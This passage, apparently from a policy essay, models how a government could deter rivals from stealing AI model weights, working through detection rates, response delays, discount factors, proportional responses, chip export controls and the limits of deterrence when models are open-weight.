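Each month that B waits before responding weakens its threat by about 3%. If B misses 20% of thefts and already takes 13 months to respond, it could investigate for another 14 months and still deter A, provided that it forgave none of the thefts it detected. If it misses 60% but detects the rest immediately, it can investigate for only three months. Most of the known false accusations were discredited within about a month, so waiting that long seems worth the weaker threat in both cases.

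B could use the time to ask A privately about the evidence. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Each company held part of the evidence, and they connected the parts only by talking to each other. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found out that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

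Suppose a query takes a month and clears up half of B's false alarms. With β at 20% and the 12-month lag, the highest g that deters falls only from 36.5% to 35%. If A's denials also persuade B to drop one real case in ten, it falls to 28%. That is still tolerable, but B should secure its evidence before asking, since a guilty rival could use the warning to destroy its own records or learn how B detects thefts.

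B can also limit the size of its response. With β at 20% and a 12-month lag, a response that makes A lose 1.9 points deters as well as one that makes A lose 3 points but that B withholds 36.5% of the time. The milder response is better if B has made a mistake, because if A answers in the same proportion, each reply does about a third less harm than the one before, and the feud fades instead of repeating at full strength. When β is 60%, however, the response would have to make A lose 3.9 points. Each reply would do more harm than the act it answered, and a feud would grow.

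Better protection can help where retaliation alone fails. At β = 60% with a 12-month lag, A would stop stealing if its gain fell from 1 point to 0.76, even if B detected no more thefts. B could reduce A's gain by making the operation more expensive or more likely to fail. For a government that misses most thefts, better protection is safer than a harsher threat because it works equally well against insiders, criminals and states that the government can't identify.

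### Whether the future matters enough

All these rules assume that A fears the later consequences of a theft, but one theft could be so valuable that A would not fear them. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do most AI research, progress could become so fast that a single act of sabotage puts a country permanently behind. The argument concerns sabotage, but a theft at that stage might have a similar effect by giving the thief the system that does the research.

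No threat of retaliation can deter a theft that decides the contest. Suppose B could take 3 points from A every month forever, starting 13 months after the theft. At δ = 0.97, A's losses would have a present value of about 67 points, so the threat would not deter a theft worth 70. If the theft also let A prevent retaliation, the threat would have no deterrent effect.

Most thefts would probably be worth much less. With a major release every six months, a model stolen a year ago is two generations old. A would have to keep stealing to stay level, which gives B more chances to catch it and A something to lose by being caught. A also needs enough chips to run the model, and the new American rule suggests that Chinese developers do not have all the chips they want. The exception is a model that speeds up A's research, because A would keep that benefit after the model was out of date.

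Fast progress also brings the end of the contest closer, which lowers δ, the value A places on next year relative to this one. If B misses 20% of thefts and responds after 13 months, it can deter A only if δ is at least 46%. If B misses 60% but responds within a month, 21% is enough. A rival that sees a 60% chance of the race ending within a year has a yearly δ of at most 40%, so B can still deter it with the quick response but not with the slow one. Governments that expect AI to advance very fast should therefore spend more on responding quickly than on catching more thefts, which reverses the ranking in the worked example.

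Unequal stakes are a more immediate problem for the United States and China. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Hugging Face, for instance, analysed the July intrusion with a downloaded copy of Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The United States would gain nothing by stealing a model that anyone can download, and China would lose nothing. For such models, b is close to zero, so literal tit-for-tat, in which the United States steals weights in return, would not deter theft.

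Washington would have to threaten something else, such as access to chips. Moonshot's forecast suggests that this could hurt a great deal. But the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips for years, and restrictions that stay in place whether or not China steals cannot deter theft. To use chips as a threat, Washington would have to offer to relax some controls while China refrained from stealing, and China would have to believe that Washington would not reimpose them immediately after a false alarm.
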